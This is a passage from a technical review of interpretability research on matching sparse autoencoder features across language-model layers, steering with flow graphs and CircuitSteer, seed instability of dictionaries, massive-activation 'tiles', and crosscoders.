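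Some of the experiment's results should be impossible. After removing an MLP predecessor, the researchers sometimes found that an attention predecessor in the same layer had become active, even though the attention block runs before the MLP and so can't be affected by a change to the MLP's output. The researchers describe these cases as sporadic and not very common, but some of the other changes between groups may also be noise.

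### Steering along a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues then used their flow graphs to steer Gemma 2 2B. In the first task, they tried to stop the model writing about scientific concepts such as particles and black holes. They chose ten features on this theme, one at layer 3 and the others between layers 18 and 24, and built a flow graph from each. They reduced the features in these graphs, either at one layer or at all layers up to a chosen one. As the baseline, they reduced only the ten starting features.

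The model continued a single prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, for up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 0 to 5 for coherence and for how much it concerned the theme. The total score was

$$(1-\text{behavioural score})\times\text{coherence},$$

which makes sense only if the ratings are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A coherent text that still mentions physics a little, with ratings of 1 for the theme and 4 for coherence, scores $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. A text with no physics and a coherence of 3 scores 0.6. The measure therefore gives a clumsy text that avoids the subject almost as much credit as a good text that mostly avoids it.

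Steering with the flow graph beat steering with the starting features, and its results depended less on the choice of $r$. The researchers suggest that several small changes disturb the activations less than one large change. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the links from the effect of having more features. The researchers also reported the best of many layers for the flow graph, whereas the baseline was a fixed set of features. They could have tested the links by steering with the same number of features on the same theme, found by searching descriptions at each layer.

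In the second task, they tried to make the model write about a theme. The themes were anger, mental health, weddings and religion, with one starting feature for each, all from layer 12. The researchers added the decoder vectors of the features in the graph on every token, with a coefficient that could decrease with depth:

$$s'=s\,e^{\alpha l}.$$

They chose $\alpha=-0.05$ by checking a small batch of texts by hand. With this value, the coefficient at layer 20 is 37% of $s$. Steering at all layers up to a chosen one usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. When they steered at a single layer, layer 12 was not always the best.

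The prompt was just "I think", and the judge had instructions to give credit for any explainable connection with the theme. A text in Latin, for example, could score highly for the history of Rome. The measure can therefore detect loosely related output, but a high score doesn't show that the graph had tracked one concept.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the links can be useful. The researchers built flow graphs from ten features about research methods, all between layers 12 and 25. Steering worked best with features at layer 5, which they found by following the links backward. However, they chose parts of the graphs by hand and did not tune the settings properly, and they say that tuning might lead to a different conclusion.

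Steering results also depend on how well the labels fit the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, studied this on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. They steered Gemma 2 9B with single features, without matching. Steering came close to a fine-tuned reference method when they chose and labelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, but features with the usual automatic labels did much worse. Prompting the model still did better than both.

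They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that matched the requested concept, and they describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model. So if steering along a flow graph fails, the links may still be correct, and the cause may be a poor label or a mistaken judge.

### CircuitSteer and its edges

Saadatinia and colleagues released CircuitSteer in August 2026 to make steering along such graphs more systematic. To link two features, it uses a cutoff of 1.5 for both activations and 0.10 for their cosine similarity. The cosine cutoff is far below the 0.5 that Laptev and colleagues used for their graphs. It corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so it mainly excludes pairs of features that are nearly perpendicular or point in opposing directions.

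Each link's score is the difference between its frequencies on the target prompts $\mathcal D_+$ and the contrasting prompts $\mathcal D_-$:

$$S=P(\text{link}\mid\mathcal D_+)-P(\text{link}\mid\mathcal D_-).$$

If a link occurs on 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, its score is 0.30. They keep at most 30 links scoring above 0.05. At each layer, they average the decoder vectors of all features in the remaining links, multiply this average by a coefficient $\lambda$, and add the result to the residual stream. A negative $\lambda$ steers away from the behaviour.

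They tested the method on toxic text (from the RealToxicityPrompts and Jigsaw datasets), angry text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). Each test used 100 prompts that were not used to build the vectors. The score is the average fall in the measured behaviour. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and counted a setting only if steering multiplied perplexity by between 0.01 and 1.5 and reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02.

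The eight baselines included contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. Two others, RepE and SAE-SSV, appear in the table below. RepE steers with linear directions found from the activations, and SAE-SSV steers with sparse autoencoder features at one layer.

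| Model and task | CircuitSteer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.113 | 0.119 (ITI) |
| Gemma 2 2B, Jigsaw | 0.072 | 0.027 (ITI) |
| Gemma 2 2B, anger | 0.135 | 0.230 (ITI) |
| Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | 0.057 | None valid |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.128 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jigsaw | 0.034 | 0.077 (ITI) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, anger | 0.091 | 0.147 (RepE) |
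| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 (ITI) |

CircuitSteer had the largest reduction in three of the eight tests, but it was the only method with a valid setting in all of them. Its reductions were statistically distinguishable from zero in every test except Jigsaw on Llama. The researchers report the best of several coefficients for each method, which makes the reductions look somewhat larger than they would with a coefficient fixed in advance. The perplexity limits also allow very low values. In one comparison on Llama, steered text counted as valid with only 12% of the original perplexity, although text that predictable may be repetitive.

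On Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model with TopK dictionaries, CircuitSteer with the same settings reduced toxicity by 0.451 at the strongest coefficient, compared with 0.417 for CAA, a simple method, applied at several layers. CircuitSteer did better at three of the four coefficients tested, but its advantage was fairly small.

CircuitSteer's good fluency may come partly from making only small changes to the residual stream. Decoder vectors in Gemma Scope have length 1, so their average has length 1 at most, and a coefficient of −3 moves the residual stream by no more than 3 at each of the four layers. Jørgensen and Hansen set the activation of a single feature to values between 100 and 575 in their larger Gemma model. CAA's vectors are differences between average activations and can be much longer unless rescaled. With the same coefficient at the same four layers of Gemma, CAA multiplied perplexity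 by 6.37, while CircuitSteer multiplied it by 0.92. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this difference to the alignment of the features, but the two methods may simply have changed the residual stream by very different amounts.

### What steering shows about the links

Saadatinia and colleagues tested which parts of their method matter by changing one part at a time. The table gives the reduction for each version at a fixed coefficient, with a dash where perplexity fell outside the limits.

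| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No cosine condition | — | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only links with opposing directions | — | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random projection instead of the trained autoencoder | — | 0.062 | — | — |
| One layer only | — | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

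The paper concludes that trained features, aligned directions and several layers are all necessary. The first column supports this, because only the full method has a valid setting for sycophancy on Gemma. The other columns are less clear. For toxicity on Gemma, dropping the cosine condition gave a larger reduction than the full method, and a random projection achieved most of the effect. For sycophancy on Llama, steering at one layer worked better than the full method and raised perplexity less, to 1.04 times the original rather than 1.49. The paper nevertheless describes the full method as the only version on Llama that combines a meaningful reduction with preserved fluency.

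Changing the cosine cutoff also made little difference. In a separate toxicity test, the researchers varied it from 0.05 to 0.30, and the reduction in toxicity stayed between 0.087 and 0.098 on Llama and between 0.051 and 0.095 on Gemma, where higher cutoffs did slightly better. If steering depended strongly on correct links, the rule for accepting links would probably matter more.

When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts from the toxicity dataset with ordinary web text, the new and original graphs had only about 7% of their combined links in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.071). But the steering vectors still had an average cosine of 0.60 with the original ones, and toxicity still fell by 0.118, compared with 0.167 before. Each steering vector averages many decoder vectors, so it can stay similar even when the links that selected them change. For sycophancy, where the questions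 are multiple-choice, contrasting with ordinary text removed the effect completely, probably because the links then reflected the question format instead of the behaviour.

Steering can therefore succeed even when the graph misrepresents how the model works. Suppose insults activate one feature at layer 6 and another at layer 12 through separate mechanisms, but the graph links them as cause and effect. Suppressing both would still make the text less insulting. CircuitSteer would apply the same vectors if the two features qualified through links to other features instead, because the steering doesn't use the link itself.

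A reduction in toxicity is good evidence that the chosen directions affect toxic text. Testing the link between the matched features would require suppressing only the feature at layer 6 and checking whether the one at layer 12 weakens more than other features active on the same text. The removal experiment of Laptev and colleagues comes closer to this test, but it covers only single layers and doesn't control for the overlap between decoder vectors.

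## How much mismatch comes from the dictionaries themselves

An unmatched feature may be something the model has just computed, or the two dictionaries may represent the same content differently. Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same layer from different random initial weights shows how much mismatch arises even when the layer is the same.

### Two dictionaries for the same layer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries trained with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. For an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds. Features also differed between seeds at several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several autoencoder designs. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than dictionaries trained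 with a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), even at the same sparsity.

If dictionaries at neighbouring layers were this unstable, a match rate of 30% between them would be no evidence that the layer had changed anything. A rough correction is possible. Let $q$ be the share of features that find a match when the model has not changed, and $c$ the share that the model really carries over to the next layer. If the two are independent, the observed match rate is

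$$m=q\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{m}{q}.$$

With $m=40\%$ and $q=60\%$, the model carries over about 67% of the features, so about one third are new. Using the raw match rate alone would put the new share at 60%.

The value of $q$ varies too much between studies for researchers to reuse a published figure. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries at the middle layers of ten models. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and found that runs shared between 47% and 66% of their features. The rate also depended on depth, and in Pythia-1.4B it was 30% at layer 3, 63% at layer 12 and 65% at layer 23.

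The most detailed study is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the researchers behind SAE Match and the flow graphs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, all on the same data in the same order. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and the team calls these stable. Another 8–10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

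They repeated the measurement at other layers:

| Model | Layer | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

In GPT-2, a search for predecessors will therefore fail more often in the early layers even if the model creates no more features there than in later layers. Early dictionaries also look less stable in Gemma 2 2B. But the unstable share is small at all three layers, so instability can explain only a small part of the differences between early and late layers that Laptev and colleagues reported.

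Gerasimov and colleagues also matched features in GPT-2 to the next layer, using the same cutoff of 0.7. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match there, so $q$ and $c$ are not independent and the correction above is only approximate. The result also suggests training a second dictionary at a feature's own layer before calling the feature newborn, to see whether it reappears. If it does not, the lack of a match in the previous layer is weak evidence about the model.

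A second check is to search several dictionaries at the earlier layer. A feature that appears in half of all training runs would be missing from all four of a set of independently trained dictionaries only about 6% of the time.

### What the unstable features are

In GPT-2, unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they often respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Removing unstable features hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. A list of features that seem to appear at some layer may therefore contain a disproportionate number that respond to letter patterns.

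But unstable features are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of these features differ between runs but lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional subspace of activation space.

In a synthetic test of how dictionaries can differ between training runs, researchers generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in one shared plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane almost equally well, and the starting weights determine which set a run finds. If two layers contained the same plane, matching features one at a time could therefore suggest that most of its features had been replaced. The researchers claim only that this mechanism is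 sufficient to produce instability, not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

### Three ways to count matches

The reported amount of mismatch also depends on what counts as a match. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied how dictionaries change when one removes weights from a language model, and defined three measures for comparing a dictionary A with a dictionary B at a cutoff $\tau$:

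- The one-way match rate is the share of features in A whose best match in B has a cosine of at least $\tau$.
- The mutual-nearest-neighbour rate counts a feature in A only if it is also the best match of its best match, again with a cosine of at least $\tau$.
- Greedy one-to-one matching pairs the two most similar features, sets them aside, pairs the next two, and continues as long as the cosine is at least $\tau$. The rate is the share of features in A that end up with a partner.

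Mutual nearest neighbours are always partners under greedy matching, since neither has a better option elsewhere. And any feature with a greedy partner above the cutoff also has a best match above it. The mutual rate is therefore never higher than the greedy rate, and the greedy rate is never higher than the one-way rate. The two-feature example used earlier, in which $a_1$ has cosines of 0.96 and 0.80 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $a_2$ has cosines of 0.28 and 0.60, gives these rates:

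| Cutoff | One-way from A | One-way from B | Mutual | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same four vectors can give a match rate of 100% or 50%, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the rate also depends on which dictionary the search starts from.

The choice of rule matters less between seeds than this example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their one-way search with an optimal one-to-one assignment and found almost the same set of matched features. The rule probably matters more between layers, where features can actually split and merge. The cutoff matters in both settings. For every type of autoencoder Gerasimov and colleagues tested, a stricter cutoff reduced the share of stable features and increased the share of unstable ones. The usual cutoff of 0.7 is fairly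 lenient, because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two vectors. At that angle, about half of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

Borobia and colleagues reported much lower agreement between seeds than the other studies did. They trained TopK dictionaries on three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) and found mutual match rates of only 1.1–3.9% at a cutoff of 0.7. When they compared a dictionary for the original model with one for a lightly pruned model, 50–80% of the features matched. They conclude that this match rate is far above the noise from random seeds and so reflects a real effect of pruning.

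The matches between the original and pruned models could come from the dictionaries' shared starting weights. These comparisons use seed 0 as the reference, so both dictionaries probably started from the same random weights. If training left many features close to where they started, dictionaries with the same seed would match well and dictionaries with different seeds would hardly match at all, whatever the model contained. This would also fit the paper's main finding, that features which rarely fire survive pruning best, because rare features receive fewer updates during training. Comparing the original model's seed 0 with the pruned model's seed 1 would test this explanation. Dictionaries at layers 10 and 11 could also match only because they started from identical weights.

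### False births and deaths from splitting and absorption

Even well-trained dictionaries can divide the same content at different levels of detail. Suppose the dictionary at layer 10 has one feature for legal terms, with direction $p$, and the dictionary at layer 11 has two narrower ones, for contracts and for trials. Each narrower direction consists of $p$ plus a perpendicular part of its own. If that part is 1.2 times as long as $p$, the cosine with the general feature is

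$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1.2^2}}\approx 0.64 .$$

At a cutoff of 0.7, the general feature counts as vanished and two features count as new. At 0.5, a backward search finds a split, while a mutual search finds that one feature persisted and one appeared. All three descriptions are wrong if the model represents legal terms the same way at both layers.

A dictionary's size affects how finely it divides concepts, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Leask and others that found different features at different sizes. In their own results, no size is generally safest. When they increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%, and at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B the stable share fell from 68.1% to 50.9%. These figures include every cause of instability, so they don't show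 how much comes from splitting. Using dictionaries of the same size at each layer helps, but two dictionaries of equal size can still split different concepts.

Absorption can produce a wrong link as well as a missing one. In the earlier example, a feature for "short" took over a case of the general feature for words that start with S. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions $s$ and $g$, and the residual stream on the token "short" contains $1.2\,g+s$ at both layers. The layer 10 dictionary uses both features. The layer 11 dictionary uses a single feature that points along the sum, which lowers the sparsity penalty because one fewer feature is active. This absorbing feature has a cosine of 0.77 with $g$ and 0.64 with $s$.

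The nearest-direction rule would therefore match the "short" feature at layer 11 to the general S feature as its predecessor, and the earlier "short" feature would have no successor above 0.7. If absorption occurred only at layer 10 instead, the "short" feature at layer 11 would have no predecessor above 0.7 along its own direction and might be mistaken for a new feature.

### Dictionaries with different L0

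Sparser dictionaries are under more pressure to absorb and merge features, so a difference in L0 between two layers can also create mismatch. The first five dictionaries in the SAE Match experiments have uneven L0 values, which set a minimum amount of mismatch. A permutation gives each feature one partner, so if 59 features are active on a typical token at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, at least 66 of the 125 have an inactive partner.

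| Layers | L0 | Later activations without an active partner | Earlier activations without an active partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 102 to 108 | at least 6% | – |
| 1 to 2 | 108 to 141 | at least 23% | – |
| 2 to 3 | 141 to 59 | – | at least 58% |
| 3 to 4 | 59 to 125 | at least 53% | – |

Someone counting active features would see most of layer 2's features disappear at layer 3 and about half of layer 4's features newly appear, even if the model itself has no such pattern. This may be part of why Balagansky and colleagues predicted the next layer better when the dictionaries had more similar L0 values.

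Seed instability may help explain why the matched prediction between layers 20 and 21 explained the most variance at an L0 of about 70. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 from 32 to 80, the variance explained by the reconstruction rose from 86% to 90%, but the share of unstable features also rose, from 5.3% to 11.8%. A matched prediction needs both a good reconstruction and features that exist in both dictionaries, so it could do best at an intermediate L0. However, JumpReLU dictionaries, the type in Gemma Scope, showed no such trend. Their unstable share stayed between 3.4% and 4.9% as L0 rose from 29 to 93. Balagansky and colleagues suggested that many active features are difficult to match at once, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

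### How errors add up along a chain

Wrong links accumulate along a chain, as lost meanings do in the SAE Match example. If a tenth of the links are wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-link chain will be intact 35% of the time, and all 24 links of the particle-physics graph will be right 8% of the time. To keep 90% of ten-link chains intact, 99% of links must be correct.

In practice, errors are probably not independent, so more long chains should survive than independence would predict. The average GPT-2 feature reappears in 75% of dictionaries. If every feature had exactly this chance, only 6% would be present in ten further dictionaries in a row. But about half of the features reappear at least 95% of the time, which gives each of them at least a 60% chance of being present in all ten, so roughly 30% or more of all features would survive. This estimate uses different seeds at one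 layer as a stand-in for different layers, and it ignores any change in the model from layer to layer. Long chains are therefore more credible for some features than for others, and checking whether each feature on a chain reappears under another seed would help identify which.

When a feature's partner is missing and no cutoff stops the chain, every later link follows the wrong concept. This may be why the particle-physics graph ended at a feature about family relationships.

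### Why random directions are too easy a baseline

How similar would the best match be if the directions were random? The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.021 for Gemma 2 2B with its 2,304 dimensions. The largest of $M$ such cosines is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 9.70}{2304}}\approx 0.09$$

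for $M=16{,}384$. This formula slightly overestimates, and the typical value is closer to 0.08. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about a million features, would raise it only to 0.11.

Laptev and colleagues used cutoffs of 0.15 and 0.5, which are both above this level, at seven and 24 standard deviations from zero. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, so 0.15 would be a poor cutoff because a random feature would often have a match above it.

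Real decoder vectors have a higher chance level than random ones, partly because they don't spread evenly over all dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that GPT-2's unstable features effectively use about 59–65% of the available dimensions, and stable ones about 80%. If Gemma's features used 60%, the formula would give 0.12 instead of 0.09. The chance level is also higher because features for related subjects tend to point in similar directions. When a feature's true predecessor is missing, the search may find a related feature, such as another one about numbers, with a moderate cosine that passes a lenient cutoff.

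Finally, many features may share part of one common direction. If two features each have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, the direction alone contributes 0.25 to the cosine between them, so they would pass the 0.15 cutoff even if they had nothing else in common.

A better baseline would therefore use learned features, for example the best cosine between a feature and the dictionary of a distant, unrelated layer. As a related control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cutoffs, few of these features were stable, whereas the trained model kept a large stable group. Yet automatic descriptions of the random model's features scored highly. So plausible descriptions, which Balagansky and colleagues used to judge their matches, can't show on their own that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

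### Massive activations

In many models, one direction dominates the residual stream. A few entries of the residual stream vector become extremely large at a few token positions, often the first. The model uses these values, called massive activations, to create attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb attention without contributing much content. Delisle and Tan found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

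TopK dictionaries can describe this direction in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The two features

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,$$

each with activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, add up to exactly $a\,v$, because their $u$ parts cancel. Another run can use a different perpendicular direction and reconstruct the same vector perfectly. Features from the two runs then have a cosine of only $\cos^2\theta$. With $\theta=80$ degrees this is 0.03, so no method that compares decoder vectors would match them.

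Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each dictionary contained between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active features, which is too few to explain the general instability between seeds. But tiles look extremely important when removed one at a time, because removing one leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled. At 80 degrees, removing one tile causes a squared error of about $8.3\,a^2$, while removing both causes only $a^2$.

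When Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose after their removal, most of the top-ranked features were tiles. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In five heavily affected models, runs shared only 5–11% of the top 50 but 47–63% of all features. Matching one to one instead of one way changed the results by less than 0.3 percentage points. The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and their runs shared 87% and 92% of the top 50.

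This is compatible with the finding that stable features matter most, because the studies measured different things. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable features, so a few dozen tiles would have little effect on their results. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over the whole dictionary. The problem is confined to the top of the importance ranking, where researchers often look for interesting features. A researcher who built flow graphs for the most important features of an affected model would mostly be tracing tiles.

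Tiles may also produce births and deaths at particular depths. In Pythia-160M, the dominant direction accounts for 10% of the variance after layer 0, 59% after layer 2, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. The model does write a large new signal into the stream in the early layers, but a flow graph could record it as dozens of new features with no predecessors, each of which might then also fail to match at the next layer.

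The training objective strongly affects the mismatch. An L1 penalty discourages tiles because they need larger activations than a single feature pointing along $v$. With such a penalty and ReLU activations, runs shared 95–100% of the top 50 features in every model. Adding a similar penalty to GPT-2's TopK dictionaries raised the shared portion from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

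Another remedy, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the proportion of top-50 features shared between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. Neither remedy makes the dictionaries as a whole reproducible. With or without the bypass, runs shared 44–68% of all their features.

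Crosscoders, which train one dictionary on several layers at once, have the same weakness. Delisle and Tan trained them on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, with three seeds each. For layers 12 and 16, different seeds shared 73% of all features but only 2.7% of the top 50, here ranked by their effect on the reconstruction. Bypassing the dominant direction at each layer raised the top-50 figure to 93%, while bypassing a random direction left it at 3.3%. A crosscoder records which vectors at two layers belong to one feature, but another seed may still produce a different set of features.

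The share of features that seem to belong to only one layer also depended on how the crosscoder was trained, even when the activations were the same. With one form of sparsity penalty and an average of about 2,700 active features, 21% of the features wrote almost entirely to layer 16. With a stronger penalty and 63 active features, 1% did. With a slightly different penalty, or with the TopK rule, none did.

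## Crosscoders compared with chains of matched features

A crosscoder needs no matching after training, because a single dictionary covers several layers and each feature keeps the same index at all of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They presented it as a preliminary research update and asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting.

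### One activation and a decoder vector for each layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ on one token. The crosscoder has an encoder matrix for every layer and adds up their outputs before applying the nonlinearity:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h_\ell+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right).$$

Evidence for a feature can come from any layer, but the result is one activation per feature on each token. Every layer has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's vector from the shared activations:

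$$\hat h_\ell=b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\ell}.$$

Feature $i$ therefore adds $f_i\,d_i^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. Its direction and length may differ between layers, but it is active on the same tokens at all of them. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_{\ell}\|d_i^{\ell}\| .$$

A crosscoder's sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors. Halving an activation and doubling all the decoder vectors leaves the penalty unchanged, so the lengths don't need to be fixed at 1 to prevent activations from shrinking during training. The lengths can then show how strongly a feature is present at each layer.

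The penalty could instead use the length of all the decoder vectors joined into one long vector, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|^2}$. This choice affects how many layers a feature seems to span. Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of length 1 at all 18 layers of a model. With the sum, its penalty is 18 times its activation, the same as the total for 18 separate features that each write to one layer with that activation. With the joint length, the shared feature's penalty is only $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$ times its activation, while the total for the 18 separate features is still 18 times that activation.

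The joint length therefore favours shared features. The sum is neutral, and the main advantage of sharing under it is that one feature takes up one place in the dictionary instead of 18. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments and recommend the joint length only for work that doesn't need to find layer-specific features or to compare losses with separate autoencoders. The joint length's bias towards shared features would explain why Delisle and Tan found layer-specific features under the sum but none under the joint length.

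### Spans and changing directions

The lengths $\|d_i^1\|,\|d_i^2\|,\dots$ form a profile of the feature across layers. If a feature's lengths over five layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, it peaks at the third layer. It spans two layers if the cutoff is half the maximum length, and four if the cutoff is a quarter. Measuring a feature's span with a crosscoder therefore requires choosing a cutoff, as does deciding whether to accept a match.

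Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and plotted the profiles of 50 randomly chosen features. Most features peaked at one layer and declined on either side of it, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many had substantial lengths at most or even all layers.

Gradual growth has at least two explanations. Several layers may build the feature together, which the researchers call cross-layer superposition, or one layer may produce it and the next may amplify it. They consider their results consistent with both. Before training, they rescaled each layer's activations separately so that every layer counted about equally in the loss. If the plotted lengths are in these rescaled units, a feature that stays the same size in a growing residual stream will appear to shrink.

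Most features' decoder vectors were much more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but their directions still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features kept a fairly stable direction over their whole span, while at least one persisted throughout the model as its direction changed rapidly. The researchers conclude that the model does not just carry such features along passively.

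Yun and colleagues' earlier dictionary for all layers could not have shown this drift, because each of its features had the same direction at every layer. A crosscoder instead identifies a feature across layers by the data it activates on.

### What joint training costs and saves

A crosscoder with $F$ features for 18 layers takes as much computation to train as 18 separate autoencoders with $F$ features each, although the autoencoders have $18F$ features in total. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches in three ways:

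| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss for the same total number of features | Crosscoder substantially better |
| Loss for the same training computation | Crosscoder about half as efficient at large budgets |
| Reconstruction error against the number of active features in the whole model | Crosscoder much better |

The last result depends partly on the counting method. A feature that persists through all 18 layers adds 1 to the crosscoder's count of active features and 18 to the total for the separate autoencoders. Matching the autoencoder features first and counting each chain once would shrink the gap. The researchers acknowledge that grouping features with similar activations could in theory remove the same redundancy. They expect this to be difficult in practice because training is random, but did not try it. The low agreement between seeds in other studies supports their expectation,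 although crosscoders also depend on the seed.

A hypothetical circuit illustrates how a crosscoder can use fewer features than separate dictionaries. Two features are present at five consecutive layers, and the MLPs at the third and fourth layers combine them into another feature, which persists to the fifth. Separate dictionaries describe this with 13 features, five for each of the original two and three for the new one, while a crosscoder needs only three in total. Matching would also group the 13 features into three chains, but only if it correctly found all ten links between duplicates.

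### Crosscoders that read from one layer

The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that a feature can read from all the layers it writes to. Its contribution at layer 3 may depend on the residual stream at layer 15, which the model computes later. The crosscoder can still describe what the layers have in common, but it is unsuitable for explaining how the model's computation works.

In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to perform equally well. For the same training computation, it performed slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than separate autoencoders. A feature's starting layer does not by itself settle where the feature appears, because the researchers assign starting layers before training and so choose how many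 features can start at each one. A strictly causal crosscoder predicts only activations that come after the ones it reads, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes it as a generalisation of transcoders.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers to reduce computation. The loss changed roughly in proportion to the window's size, from separate autoencoders to the full crosscoder. Adding layers to the window helped at every width, as one would expect if some features span many more layers than others.

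Another variant reads the residual stream before an MLP block and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups, with long decoder vectors only before the MLP, only after it, or in both places. The features found only after the MLP are good candidates for newborn features, and their inputs can be traced through the encoder. For example, a feature for words expressing uniqueness had inputs that each responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional", in particular contexts.

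For features present both before and after an MLP block, the two decoder vectors were only weakly similar on average. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features without changing them nonlinearly, but in a different direction. If so, comparing decoder vectors across the block would miss many real links. Droste and colleagues' intervention results in Pythia-160M also support this.

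### A feature that turns with depth

Suppose a feature is active on the same tokens and at the same strength in four successive layers, but its direction turns by 30 degrees from each layer to the next.

| Layer | Cosine with the first layer's direction | Cosine with the previous layer's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.87 |

Direct matching by decoder vectors loses the feature by layer 4, as it did with the 40-degree turns in the earlier example. A chain can still follow the feature if every dictionary along the way contains it.

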